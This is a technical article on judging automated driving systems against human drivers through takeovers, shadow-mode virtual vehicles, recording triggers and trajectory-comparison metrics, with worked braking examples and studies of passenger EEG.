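When the system drives, a person in the driver's seat watches and intervenes if necessary. The California Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for such tests, and the rules in its *Order to Adopt* require the test driver to monitor the surroundings, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. Each takeover can flag a situation that the system may have handled poorly, and the car needs no software to compare the driver's decisions with the system's. But test drivers use their own judgement about when to take over, so the threshold may vary between drivers or during a shift.

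Many takeovers are precautionary. Aurora uses "disengagement" for occasions when its operators took back control because they thought an unsafe situation might occur, or because they "didn't like how the vehicle was driving". A supervisor who dislikes a jerky but safe lane change therefore produces the same kind of flag as one who prevents a crash. Companies have good reason to encourage caution, since a supervisor who waited for proof of danger would sometimes act too late, but this caution produces many false alarms.

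Other interventions come late. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead. A person driving the car could stop in time by braking immediately at 2.4 m/s². A supervisor may first wait to see whether the system will brake. After one second at constant speed, stopping in time requires 3.7 m/s², and after two seconds it requires 7.9 m/s², about as much as the tyres allow. The supervisor must either take over before it is clear that the system has failed, or wait until there is almost no room left to stop. The opinion article published by SAE rejects the premise that a human observer can react fast enough to prevent harm. That objection is strong for sudden hazards like this one but weaker for slow ones, such as when the system lets the car drift towards a lane marking over several seconds.

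A late takeover also comes well after the error that caused it. If the perception system lost track of a pedestrian two seconds before the supervisor braked, a recording that starts at the moment of braking will not include that error.

If the supervisor looks away, there may be no flag. In shadow mode, the driver has to watch the road because nobody else is driving. A supervisor can look away for several seconds without immediate consequence, so an hour without takeovers may mean that the system drove well or that the supervisor wasn't watching. As the system improves, the supervisor has less to do and may pay less attention, so takeovers can fall for either reason. An engineer needs a camera on the supervisor to tell which.

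Developers also should not treat the steering just after a takeover as a model of good driving. *Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior* (2016) describes a Stanford study of one kind of handover in a purpose-built test vehicle. Harbott, one of the researchers, cautioned that anyone designing a different handover method would need to study it in detail. Until they do, the takeover is useful for locating a difficult moment, but the path the supervisor steers afterwards is weaker evidence of what the system should have done.

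### Continuing the drive in simulation

After a takeover, developers can use simulation to estimate what the system would have done. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that automates this. In one test, a driving algorithm was turning left at a T-junction while another car approached from the opposite direction. As the two cars neared the point where their paths crossed, the safety operator judged the risk too high, took over and slowed down. The other car went through first at 19 km/h.

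From the moment of the takeover, the platform continued the drive in a digital copy of the scene, with the original algorithm in control. In the simulation, the algorithm's car turned first and braked less than the operator had, while the other car slowed down and let it pass. The researchers present this as an inappropriate human takeover, which would make the flag a false alarm.

But the result depends on how the other driver is simulated. The real driver went straight through because the test car had yielded, so the recording does not show whether that driver would have slowed for a car that kept turning. If the simulated driver slows more readily than the real one would have, the simulation will make a dangerous decision look safe. A developer could repeat the simulation with drivers who brake later or not at all. If a crash occurs whenever the other driver reacts slightly late, the operator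 was right to intervene even though the most likely outcome was harmless.

### Evidence from the Californian reports

For years, California required companies that tested automated vehicles on its roads to report their disengagements. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) analysed the 8,216 reports from 2022 and the 6,562 from 2023 for the US Department of Transportation. Human drivers initiated 86 per cent of these disengagements, and the system initiated most of the rest. Many of the human interventions were precautionary, because the companies had told their drivers to disengage if they had any doubts.

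The reports also had to describe what caused each disengagement. Khan and colleagues found only 238 distinct descriptions in 2022 and 304 in 2023, so thousands of reports shared a few hundred descriptions. Older reports were even less informative. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of the period from September 2014 to November 2018, when test vehicles drove about 3.7 million miles and disengaged 159,840 times. Two companies reported about 147,000 of those disengagements, and described every human-initiated one as "operator takeover". The researchers discarded the two companies' reports and analysed 5,731 others.

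A few companies can dominate the totals. Apple filed about 73 per cent of the reports in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023. Between the two years, the proportion of reports that Khan and colleagues attributed to planning problems fell from 30 to 9 per cent. Some companies had left the programme, others had joined, and those that stayed had changed their software, their routes and the way they described events, so the fall does not show that planning software improved that much.

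Companies also used different definitions of a reportable disengagement. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the intervention and disregarded cases that would have ended harmlessly. Two companies with identical systems could each have 100 takeovers. If one reported all 100 and the other reported only the five that ended badly in simulation, the second would appear 20 times better. Reports per mile are therefore a poor way to rank companies.

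The DMV adopted new reporting rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. It dropped disengagement reporting because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must now report a takeover when the test driver is responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", which the rules define as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving. Depending on the permit, companies must also report collisions, miles driven, immobilised vehicles and breaches of traffic law, according to the legal site Inside Global Tech. Even under the old rules, the DMV did not require disengagement reports for vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to go beyond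 testing.

The change removes many precautionary takeovers from the public record, but it may also remove evidence of weaknesses in systems where nothing has broken. Khan and colleagues cite a count of the 2021 reports in which functional insufficiencies caused 69 per cent of disengagements and faults caused only 14 per cent. A detector that misses a half-hidden pedestrian while working as designed may not count as a malfunction. The DMV's definition does include situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", so what gets reported depends largely on how broadly companies interpret those words. Companies can still record every takeover for their own use, and developers searching for weaknesses should do so.

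### How the recorded scene stops fitting the system's decisions

Shadow mode has no supervisor who must decide when to intervene, but the car follows the driver, and it soon leaves the place where the system would have taken it. If the two accelerations differ by a constant $\Delta a$, the distance between the real car and the car that the system would have driven is

$$\Delta s(t)=\tfrac12\,\Delta a\,t^2$$

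A steady difference in acceleration of 0.5 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice, puts the two cars 1 metre apart after 2 seconds, 4 metres after 4 seconds and 16 metres after 8 seconds. By then their speeds differ by 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h.

Developers can avoid this drift by restarting the system's plan from the real car's position several times a second, but each restart also erases the effect of the system's mistakes. For example, if the system always plans to follow the car ahead a little too fast, each restart returns it to the gap and speed that the driver chose. The small errors therefore never add up to the dangerously short gap that they would produce on the road. Alternatively, developers can simulate a car that continues from where the system's decisions would have taken it. The errors then add up as they would on the road, but the sensor data still come from the real car's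 position instead of the simulated car's.

Software can correct some of the mismatch with simple geometry. If the imaginary car is 4 metres ahead of the real one, a parked van is 4 metres closer to it, so the software can subtract 4 metres from the recorded distance. A change in what is visible is harder to correct. A camera 4 metres further on might show a child behind the van who is hidden from the real camera, and no calculation can add that child to the recording.

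Other road users also reacted to the real car. Suppose the system would have braked for a pedestrian, but the driver judged there was enough room and kept going. In the recording, the car behind keeps going too. If the imaginary car brakes, the recorded car hits it, although the driver behind would probably have braked in reality. A program that counts collisions would record a crash that may not have been the system's fault.

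The drift is fastest during sharp disagreements, which are the ones of greatest interest. If the developers tolerate a separation of $d_{\max}$, the recording remains usable for

$$t_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_{\max}}{|\Delta a|}}$$

If the driver's acceleration differs from the system's planned acceleration by 0.5 m/s², the actual and planned positions take 2 seconds to move 1 metre apart and reach the tolerance. If the driver brakes at 7 m/s² and the system plans to hold its speed, this takes about half a second. A collision may still be two or three seconds away at that point, so the software has to estimate the danger before the outcome is known.

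### Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation

The Darmstadt researchers designed VAAFO, their version of silent testing, to account for this drift. The virtual vehicle starts from the real car's state and then follows the system's commands, so the two cars can end up in different places.

A coordinate transformation corrects the positions of surrounding objects. The sensors measure an object's position $\mathbf q_r$ relative to the real car. Let the real car be at position $\mathbf p_r$ on the map with heading $\theta_r$, and the virtual car at $\mathbf p_v$ with heading $\theta_v$. If $R(\theta)$ stands for a rotation by the angle $\theta$, the object's position relative to the virtual car is

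$$\mathbf q_v=R(\theta_v)^{-1}\left(\mathbf p_r+R(\theta_r)\,\mathbf q_r-\mathbf p_v\right)$$

The part in brackets gives the object's position relative to the virtual car, in map coordinates, and the rotation outside the brackets turns it to match the virtual car's heading. On a straight road, the calculation is a subtraction. If the real car is at the 100-metre mark and detects a van 30 metres ahead, the van is at 130 metres. If the virtual car is at 104 metres, the software must place the van 26 metres ahead of it. The software must also recalculate relative speeds. If the van is moving at 12 m/s, the real car at 10 m/s and the virtual car at 12 m/s, the van is pulling away from the real car but staying a constant distance from the virtual one.

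Measurement errors carry over into the virtual scene. An error of 1 degree in the real car's heading moves an object 50 metres away almost 0.9 metres sideways, which can be enough to put a parked car in the virtual car's lane. *Reduction of Uncertainties for Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Under Parallel Simulations* (Winner, Xiong and Wang, 2021) covers uncertainty in this kind of testing. The virtual scene also leaves out anything the real sensors never detected, such as a child, and the recorded car behind does not react when the virtual car brakes.

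Wang therefore limits how long each virtual car runs and starts new ones at intervals. The two key parameters are this lifetime and the "birth cycle", the time between starts. A short lifetime keeps the virtual car close to the real one, but it may end before a slow mistake becomes dangerous. With a longer lifetime, the mismatch between the two cars can account for more of the danger.

For example, with a lifetime of 4 seconds and a birth cycle of 1 second, four virtual vehicles run at once. When a pedestrian steps out, the newest virtual vehicle started less than a second earlier and is still close to the real car. If a new one started only every 4 seconds, the pedestrian might appear just before the current one expired, when it had already drifted several metres from the real car. More frequent starts take more computing power because each virtual vehicle needs its own plan, although they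 can share much of the perception work since they use the same sensor data.

### Triggers, with and without the driver

A trigger is a rule for when the software saves a recording. Wang and colleagues based their triggers on a new criticality index, which measures how safe the virtual vehicle is. A simpler measure of criticality is enough to explain the principle. It is the constant deceleration a car would need to stop before it reaches an obstacle.

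Suppose a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Both the real and the virtual car need to brake at 3.2 m/s² to stop in time. The driver brakes at 5 m/s², while the virtual car holds its speed. One second later, the real car needs to brake at only 2.1 m/s², but the virtual car needs 6.0 m/s². This would trigger a rule that saves the recording whenever the virtual car needs more than 5 m/s², as well as a rule that looks for a large difference between the braking the two cars need.

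Only the rule that detects a difference between the driver's behaviour and the system's uses the driver as a reference. The other rule assesses risk to the virtual vehicle and would give the same result if the driver's behaviour were unknown. In VAAFO, a trigger that fires when the virtual vehicle's criticality passes a limit is risk-based, even though the real driver determines where the virtual vehicle starts and what the sensors record. Because this trigger doesn't use the driver as a reference, VAAFO also works when an older automated system drives the real car.

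A risk-based trigger avoids some false alarms. If the driver brakes on an empty road to look for a house number, the virtual car continues safely and the trigger does not fire. However, it may fire when traffic is dangerous for both the real and virtual cars, for example when a lorry swerves in front of them. Comparing the criticality of the two cars' situations would show that the system did no worse than the driver.

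Risk-based triggers have a more serious weakness when perception fails. If the detector misses the pedestrian, she is not on the object list, so a program that computes the virtual car's risk from that list will leave her out. The driver's braking still reveals the problem. The risk calculation can include her if the detector finds her a second later, or if the car has a second sensor that is independent of the system under test. Otherwise a risk-based trigger is least reliable when a human reference is most valuable, so a developer has good reason to use both kinds of trigger.

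According to Wang's project page, *Verification and validation*, many existing measures of risk work only after the drive, when the whole recording is available, or consider only braking and acceleration. Wang's group has proposed a measure based on acceleration that considers several evasive manoeuvres. If a car could no longer stop in time but could still steer round an obstacle, such a measure would not treat a collision as unavoidable.

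### The ring buffer

A trigger fires only after the situation of interest has begun, so the car must already have recorded the preceding seconds. It can do this with a ring buffer, a fixed-size block of memory in which new data continually overwrite the oldest. When a trigger fires, the software copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps recording for a few more seconds. This extra footage later helps an analyst decide whether the driver or the system was right.

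The buffer has to reach back to the moment the virtual vehicle involved was started, or nobody can reconstruct how that vehicle got into danger. If the virtual vehicle has a lifetime of 4 seconds, the tracking software needs a 5-second run-up, and recording continues for 10 seconds after the trigger, each sample lasts 19 seconds. Eight cameras, each producing 30 two-megapixel images a second at 1.5 bytes per pixel, would generate 720 megabytes a second, or almost 14 gigabytes per sample. Uploading one sample over a 10 Mbit/s connection would take about three hours. Compression shortens the upload considerably, but it can also remove the faint detail that caused the detector to fail.

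Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, likewise says that vehicles must filter their recordings because storage and bandwidth are limited. Its filter separates relevant new scenarios from irrelevant ones without depending on a driver. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct familiar data.

### Experiments with lane markings and pedestrians

Wang and colleagues (2024) tried silent testing on perception alone and on a complete driving system. For perception, they used an algorithm that detects lane markings and generated adversarial versions of images from a dataset, altered to make the algorithm fail. With their evaluation metrics, they identified cases that were difficult for the algorithm.

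Testing a method on deliberately created failures is a useful check, because a method that misses them is unlikely to find natural ones. The test does not show how many failures the method would find on ordinary roads, where worn paint and wet asphalt may affect the algorithm differently from an adversarial image. The study also evaluates the algorithm's output directly, so it provides no evidence of how useful a driver's reaction is.

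The researchers tested the complete system in field experiments in which pedestrians crossed a road at different levels of criticality. They ran several virtual vehicles with different initial states alongside the real one. This let them test more situations in a single drive and discover previously unknown unsafe scenarios, particularly ones in which the system is prone to detecting objects that aren't there (false positives).

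Starting the virtual car in a different position from the real car could expose a false detection. Suppose the system wrongly detects an obstacle 1.5 metres to the right of the real car's path. The real car can pass it without reacting, and so can a virtual car that starts in the same place. But a virtual car that starts a metre further to the right would brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there, which could cause a rear-end collision in real traffic.

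The driver's actions are a less reliable reference for the extra virtual vehicles, because the driver reacted to the road from one position and at one speed. Nobody knows what the same driver would have done a metre to the right or 10 km/h faster. The driver's action may still be acceptable after a small change in the starting state, but a larger change can make it wrong. For example, braking that stops the real car in time may be too weak for a faster virtual car. Developers can therefore use the driver's action directly only for virtual vehicles that start close to the real car's state, and need a risk-based trigger for those that start far from it.

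## Measuring how far the two decisions differ

Once the driver's and the system's decisions are aligned in time, software has to express the difference between them as a number before it can flag a situation. It can compare their pedal and steering inputs, where each would take the car over the next few seconds, or what each decides about another road user. A fault that is obvious in one of these comparisons may not show up in another.

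| Level | What the software compares | Faults it can show | Faults it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Braking, acceleration and steering at each instant | Late, weak or jerky control | A wrong plan that has not yet changed the current command |
| Trajectory | Positions over the next few seconds | Wrong lane, too little clearance, failure to slow down | Poor execution of a good plan; short but dangerous delays |
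| Discrete decision | Yield, overtake, stop or ignore, for each object | A wrong choice about a detected object | Late or weak execution; objects that perception missed |

The pedestrian again steps out between parked cars, this time 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The driver brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after 32 metres. If the system holds its speed, then two seconds after the driver starts to brake it would be ½ × 3 × 2² = 6 metres further along the road than the driver's car. If it brakes equally hard but starts half a second later than the driver, the difference at that moment would be about 2.6 metres.

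### Pedal and steering commands

The simplest measure adds up the differences between the two commands over a time window:

$$D_u=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|u_h(t_k)-u_s(t_k)\right|\Delta t$$

Here $u_h(t_k)$ is the driver's command at recording time $t_k$, $u_s(t_k)$ is the system's command at the same time, $N$ is the number of recording times in the window, and $\Delta t$ is the interval between them. When the command is an acceleration, the result has units of speed. Over the two seconds, it is 6 m/s for the system that holds its speed and 1.5 m/s for the one that brakes late.

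Raw pedal positions are a poor input to this formula because they can differ even when the deceleration is the same. The driver of an electric car can decelerate at 2 m/s² just by lifting off the accelerator, while the system requests the same deceleration as a brake command. Software should therefore convert the driver's pedal positions and the system's commands to acceleration. It can also convert steering angles to sideways acceleration, which puts steering and braking in the same unit.

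*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tests how well such differences predict bad driving. The researchers trained 45 networks to steer through a simulated town. They measured each network's steering errors on recorded drives by an automated expert, then let the network drive and counted how often it reached its destination. The average squared steering error correlated only weakly with success, at 0.39 in absolute value, and so accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.61 for the average absolute error and 0.65 for a crude comparison that recorded only whether the network and the expert each steered left, straight or right.

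Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The one that crashed had made a brief, large error in a turn, which averaging over the whole recording hid. Averaging can also hide a difference in braking. A half-second lag in braking at 3 m/s² produces an average difference of only 0.15 m/s² over a ten-second sample, so a short window or the largest difference within the sample reveals it better.

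Codevilla and colleagues also tried putting the absolute value outside the sum, so that steering errors to the left and right cancel out. Small wobbles then count for little, while a steady pull to one side adds up. This did not improve the correlation, though it makes sense in theory. Changing the data helped more. When the recordings included disturbances from which the expert had to recover, the correlation for squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.54, and with two extra cameras facing sideways it reached 0.77. An engineer might therefore give special attention to moments when the driver is correcting the car's position. However, the experiment covered only steering in a simulator, and it scored whole networks, whereas a flag concerns a single moment.

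### Planned trajectories

A trajectory is a list of positions with a time attached to each one. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists average and final displacement error among the typical open-loop measures. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines them as the average distance between two trajectories and the distance at their last point:

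$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat y_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert\hat y_T-y_T\rVert$$

The symbol $\hat y_t$ stands for the system's planned position at step $t$, $y_t$ for the position that the driver's car actually reached, and $T$ for the number of steps. The double bars mean straight-line distance. With a position every half second for two seconds, the pedestrian case gives these values:

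| Measure | System holds its speed | System brakes 0.5 s late |
|---|---|---|
| Summed command difference | 6.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Average displacement error | 2.8 m | 1.5 m |
| Final displacement error | 6.0 m | 2.6 m |

Comparing trajectories can reveal a disagreement earlier than comparing commands. If the driver is about to move over for a closed lane and the system plans to stay in it, both may be steering straight now, but their positions three seconds from now differ by the width of a lane. However, comparing trajectories will not detect a brake that responds too slowly to a good plan.

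The length of the comparison also matters, because the driver's recorded path includes reactions to events that neither the driver nor the system could foresee. If a pedestrian steps out three seconds after the system made its plan, a five-second comparison counts the lack of braking in the plan as an error. A two-second comparison avoids this, and the software can repeat it with each new plan, but it may miss slower mistakes, such as a gentle drift towards the next lane.

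A small distance from the human path doesn't guarantee safety either. In the simulated drives analysed in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human path than plans from completed drives.

### Yield, overtake, stop or ignore

The third level ignores distances and compares what the human driver and the automated system each decided to do. US patent 10421460, *Evaluation framework for decision making of autonomous driving vehicle* (2019), describes a detailed way to do this. It was first filed in November 2016, according to the record of the European version, *Evaluation Framework for Decision Making of Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2021).

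A person drives while the system's planning and control modules are off and its decision module keeps running. The car keeps three logs. The perception log contains the speed, position and direction of every detected object. The driving log contains the driver's use of the throttle, brake and steering. The third log contains the system's decision to overtake each object, yield to it, stop or ignore it. In the patent's example, the car approaches a junction while another car comes from the left at 25 mph and a man with a dog nears the crossing from the right. The system may decide to yield to the other car, overtake the man and ignore a house on the corner.

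A server infers the driver's decisions from the logs. If the driver eases off the throttle and presses the brake, and the other car then passes in front, the server infers that the driver yielded to it. The server looks for the driver's decision shortly after the system's, to allow for an assumed human reaction time of about 0.75 seconds.

The server then grades the driver's decision for safety, comfort, compliance with traffic rules and time efficiency. It can do this from the rest of the recording, which shows what happened next. The system's decision can receive the same grades if it matches the driver's. Otherwise, the server has to estimate the results from the logs, since nobody carried that decision out. For example, a driver who stops at a yellow light to let another car cross gets 1.0 for safety, the highest grade, but only 0.3 for time efficiency because of the wait for the next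 green light. The system would have driven on, which is faster but less safe and possibly illegal.

Grading both decisions has an advantage over measuring the distance between them, because grades can show that the driver's decision was the worse one. But the result depends heavily on how the developers combine the grades. If driving on earned 0.6 for safety and 1.0 for time, adding the two grades would rank it above stopping, 1.6 to 1.3. It would be safer to compare the other grades only when both decisions meet a minimum for safety. The traffic rules used for grading must also be correct. According to the patent, a car in some states must yield to one arriving at the same time from its left, but the usual American rule is the opposite, so a server programmed with the patent's version would mark correct decisions as violations.

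The logs are weaker evidence of the driver's decision about each object when several objects are present. If a driver brakes at the junction, the braking looks like a response to both the car and the man, even if only one of them was the reason. The comparison also depends on the system's list of objects. If the detector misses the pedestrian between the parked cars, the log contains no decision about her to compare with the driver's. Developers could add a separate trigger for hard braking that no object on the list explains.

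### Half a second late

Two people who brake equally hard for the same pedestrian rarely start at the same instant. Comparing driver and system moment by moment counts such a delay as disagreement, and an engineer may want to know how much would remain if both had started together. The software can shift one record in time until the two fit best:

$$D(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|u_h(t_k)-u_s(t_k+\tau)\right|$$

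The shift $\tau$ is positive when the system acts after the driver. In the late-braking version of the pedestrian case, the average difference falls to zero at $\tau=0.5$ seconds because the system does exactly what the driver did, half a second later.

If the software reported only this smallest difference, it would hide the fault. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres during the half-second lag. If it then brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 39 metres in total to stop and would hit the pedestrian at about 18 km/h. It could still stop in time by braking slightly harder, at 3.4 m/s². If she were 60 metres ahead, the car would stop with 21 metres to spare even at 3 m/s². The lag and the displacement errors are the same at both distances. The software should therefore report the lag and the remaining difference as separate numbers, and an engineer has to judge the lag against the distance available.

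It also matters whether the system brakes before or after the driver. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuver* (2021) cites a 1977 experiment in which drivers had to steer round an obstacle. They took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to respond with their eyes, another 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to respond with the steering wheel, and a further 0.1 seconds to begin the manoeuvre, almost a second in total. A system that brakes up to a second before the driver may just not have this delay, so the software can allow for it. The delay does not explain why a system would brake later than the driver. If the driver took 0.75 seconds to react and the system braked half a second later, the system took 1.25 seconds.

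In shadow mode, the system can also appear to lag behind the driver because the driver has slowed the car. In the patent's example, the system first decides to go ahead of the approaching car and the man with the dog, and changes both decisions only after the driver has braked. A program that allows for a delay would wrongly count this as late agreement.

The stored plans help to show whether the lag is the system's own or a response to the driver's braking. If the plan from the moment the driver first braked already included braking half a second later, the lag is the system's own. If that plan held 50 km/h throughout and only a later plan included braking, the driver may have caused the change, or the detector may have found the pedestrian late. Either way, the comparison should use the earlier plan.

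### When several plans are acceptable

Any measure of distance from a single recorded path treats a good alternative as an error. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. *S2O* (2024) objects that the human driver may also have made a mistake.

Measuring the difference by the distance between the two positions can badly distort a ranking. If a driver overtakes a cyclist by accelerating at 2 m/s² from 18 km/h while the system plans to stay behind, the driver is 16 metres ahead of the system's planned position after four seconds. In the pedestrian case, the system that braked half a second late is only 5.6 metres from the driver's position after the same time.

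Many planners produce several possible trajectories, and the software can compare the driver with the closest one:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert\hat y_t^{(k)}-y_t\right\rVert$$

Here $K$ is the number of planned trajectories and $\hat y_t^{(k)}$ is the position at step $t$ in plan $k$. If one of the plans is to overtake the cyclist, the error is close to zero and the false alarm disappears.

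The same leniency can hide a dangerous decision. A planner that produces 20 trajectories for the pedestrian case will probably include one that brakes, even if it would have chosen to hold its speed. Adding plans never raises the smallest error and often lowers it, so the error is hard to interpret without knowing $K$. This measure works best for checking whether the system considered the driver's action.

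A further measure uses the probability that the system gave to the driver's action:

$$S=-\ln p_s(h\mid x)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the driver's action, $x$ is the situation, and $p_s(h\mid x)$ is the probability that the system assigned to that action in that situation. Because of the logarithm, the value is larger when the probability is smaller. If the system gives waiting behind the cyclist 60 per cent and overtaking 40 per cent, a driver who overtakes produces a value of 0.9. If it gives braking for the pedestrian only 1 per cent, a driver who brakes produces a value of 4.6. Unlike a distance, this value distinguishes an action that the system gave a substantial probability from one that it gave almost none.

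For a continuous quantity such as acceleration, $p_s$ is a probability density. If the system expects an acceleration $\mu$ with a spread $\sigma$ and a bell-shaped distribution, the formula becomes

$$S=\frac{(h-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

When the driver's acceleration is −3 m/s² and the system expects 0, the measure is 18.2 if the system predicts a spread of 0.5 m/s², but only 3.3 if it predicts a spread of 1.5 m/s², even though the error is the same. A system that predicts too wide a spread therefore produces few large values, and an overconfident one produces many, including some for harmless differences. Developers need to check on other recordings that actions given a probability of 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time. The measure also cannot be used with a planner that outputs one path and no probabilities.

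Researchers at Waymo instead asked people to rate possible trajectories. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, collected 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, about 12 hours in all. For each rated situation, a model generated up to 64 trajectories, software reduced them to a small selection, and trained raters scored three of these from 0 to 10. At least one of the three had to be an appropriate response. Raters deducted two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

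A system's plan then receives a score from each rated path, according to how close it comes:

$$s\times 0.1^{\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\;0\right)}$$

Here $s$ is the raters' score for the path, $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's distances from the path along the road and to the side, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the tolerances for those distances. A plan within both tolerances receives the full score, and beyond them the score drops steeply. At 40 km/h or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. At walking pace, they are half as large. The final score is the plan's best result among the three paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

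Xu and colleagues compared this rater score with average displacement error for 19 submitted systems and found only a mild correlation. One system had one of the lowest displacement errors but a much lower rater score than most, and another had the reverse. Distance from the logged path and human judgement measure different things, although the comparison cannot show which better predicts crashes.

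The pedestrian case shows a weakness in the tolerances. If the raters gave the driver's braking a 10, the system that holds its speed rightly gets the minimum of 4. But the system that brakes half a second late scores about 9.7, although it would hit the pedestrian. It is 4.1 metres from the driver's path after three seconds and 6.9 metres after five, and a tolerance wide enough for ordinary variation in driving also allows this lag. The raters judge reaction time, but only in the three paths they score. The metric is meant to rank systems over many scenes. A developer who wants to use it to flag single moments would need to add a check for collisions.

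### Which samples come first

A fleet produces more disagreements than people can review, so the software has to rank them. It can multiply the measured difference $D$ by weights for speed, road type and danger:

$$R=D\times w_{\text{speed}}\times w_{\text{road}}\times w_{\text{crit}}$$

A developer can use a criticality measure as the danger weight. Rahmani and colleagues mention two common ones, time to collision and the brake threat number. The brake threat number is usually the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the maximum the car can achieve. In the late-braking case, the car needs 3.4 m/s² when the system starts to brake and the tyres allow about 8 m/s², so the brake threat number is about 0.43.

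The table below compares that case with two others. On a motorway at 120 km/h, a driver brakes at 1.5 m/s² for a merging car that is 30 metres ahead and 5 m/s slower, while the system holds its speed. Braking at 0.4 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision, so the brake threat number is 0.05. In an empty car park, a driver at 10 km/h brakes at 3 m/s² to look at a space, while the system plans to continue. In the table, the speed weight is the speed divided by 50 km/h, and the road weight is 2 for a street with pedestrians, 1 for a motorway and 0.5 for a car park.

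| Sample | Gap after 2 s | With speed | With speed and road type | With criticality as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late braking for the pedestrian | 2.6 m | 2.6 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Merging car on the motorway | 3.0 m | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Empty car park | 4.3 m | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

The car park case ranks first and the pedestrian case last on distance alone. Weighting by speed moves the motorway case to first place, and accounting for road type narrows its lead without changing the order. The pedestrian case ranks first only when the measure includes criticality.

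The evidence for weighting by speed is thin. Codevilla and colleagues found that it did not improve the correlation between steering errors and driving success. But their expert drove at a constant 35 km/h and slowed only for turns, so speed varied little, and the weight reduced the influence of the turns, where many crashes began. Their result therefore does not show whether the weight would help on a mixture of car parks and motorways. The deceleration needed to stop also already rises with the square of the speed, so a developer who uses both weights counts speed twice, which favours motorways.

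If the software calculates criticality from the system's own object list, the criticality weight has the same blind spot as a risk-based trigger. When the detector misses the pedestrian entirely, the gap grows to 6 metres, and the weights for speed and road type bring the sample's score to 12, well ahead of the others. But the criticality weight is then zero, which moves the sample to the bottom. A minimum criticality weight of 0.1 would raise its score to 1.2, against 0.7 for the merging car. A second, independent sensor would be a better solution.

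### Measuring the reaction before it reaches the controls

The brake pedal records a reaction only after the driver has seen the hazard, decided to respond and moved a foot. An eye-tracking camera could record the reaction earlier. In the 1977 obstacle experiment, drivers' eyes responded about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds before the manoeuvre began. The direction of gaze would also show roughly where the hazard is, though a glance at a pedestrian does not show whether the driver thought braking was necessary.

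Electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity as small voltages at electrodes on the scalp, could measure a passenger's disagreement even when the passenger has no controls. In *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography*, Bertheau and Herrmann (2025) had 33 people watch a simulated vehicle waiting to turn left through oncoming traffic. The participants indicated whether they would take a gap, and the vehicle then turned or waited, acting against their choice in half of the 200 trials.

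A negative voltage known as N2 was larger roughly 250 to 430 milliseconds after the vehicle's decision became visible when the vehicle did the opposite of what the participant had chosen. The researchers found no significant effect in the three other signals they tested. They compared averages over about 99 trials of each kind per person, so the result does not show that a computer could recognise a single disagreement on the road. Some participants also rated the vehicle's behaviour as fairly acceptable when it differed from their own choice, so even a perfect reading of N2 would not separate unacceptable actions from acceptable alternatives. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, by Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann, used a similar method with 34 people who watched a supposed AI make decisions in crash dilemmas.

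In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) aimed to recognise single events. They recorded 45 hours of EEG from 15 people who sat as passengers in a driving simulator. A neural network then used about a second of signal to detect whether a hazard, such as a car cutting in, had just begun. The researchers scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards it detects and the share of harmless moments it correctly identifies as harmless, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

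The network's accuracy was 85.0 per cent when it was trained and tested on the same person, and 79.9 per cent for events with pedestrians. It fell to 77.0 per cent on a recording from a different session, and to 64.9 per cent for people it had not been trained on. If it were wrong equally often about harmless and dangerous moments, it would mark about a third of all harmless moments for a new passenger, which is far too many for a fleet. In a separate test, the network recognised approaching hazards before they began with 95.3 per cent accuracy. But the label for this test covered the five seconds before each event, when another road user was already near, so the network may partly have detected nearby traffic rather than a sense of danger.

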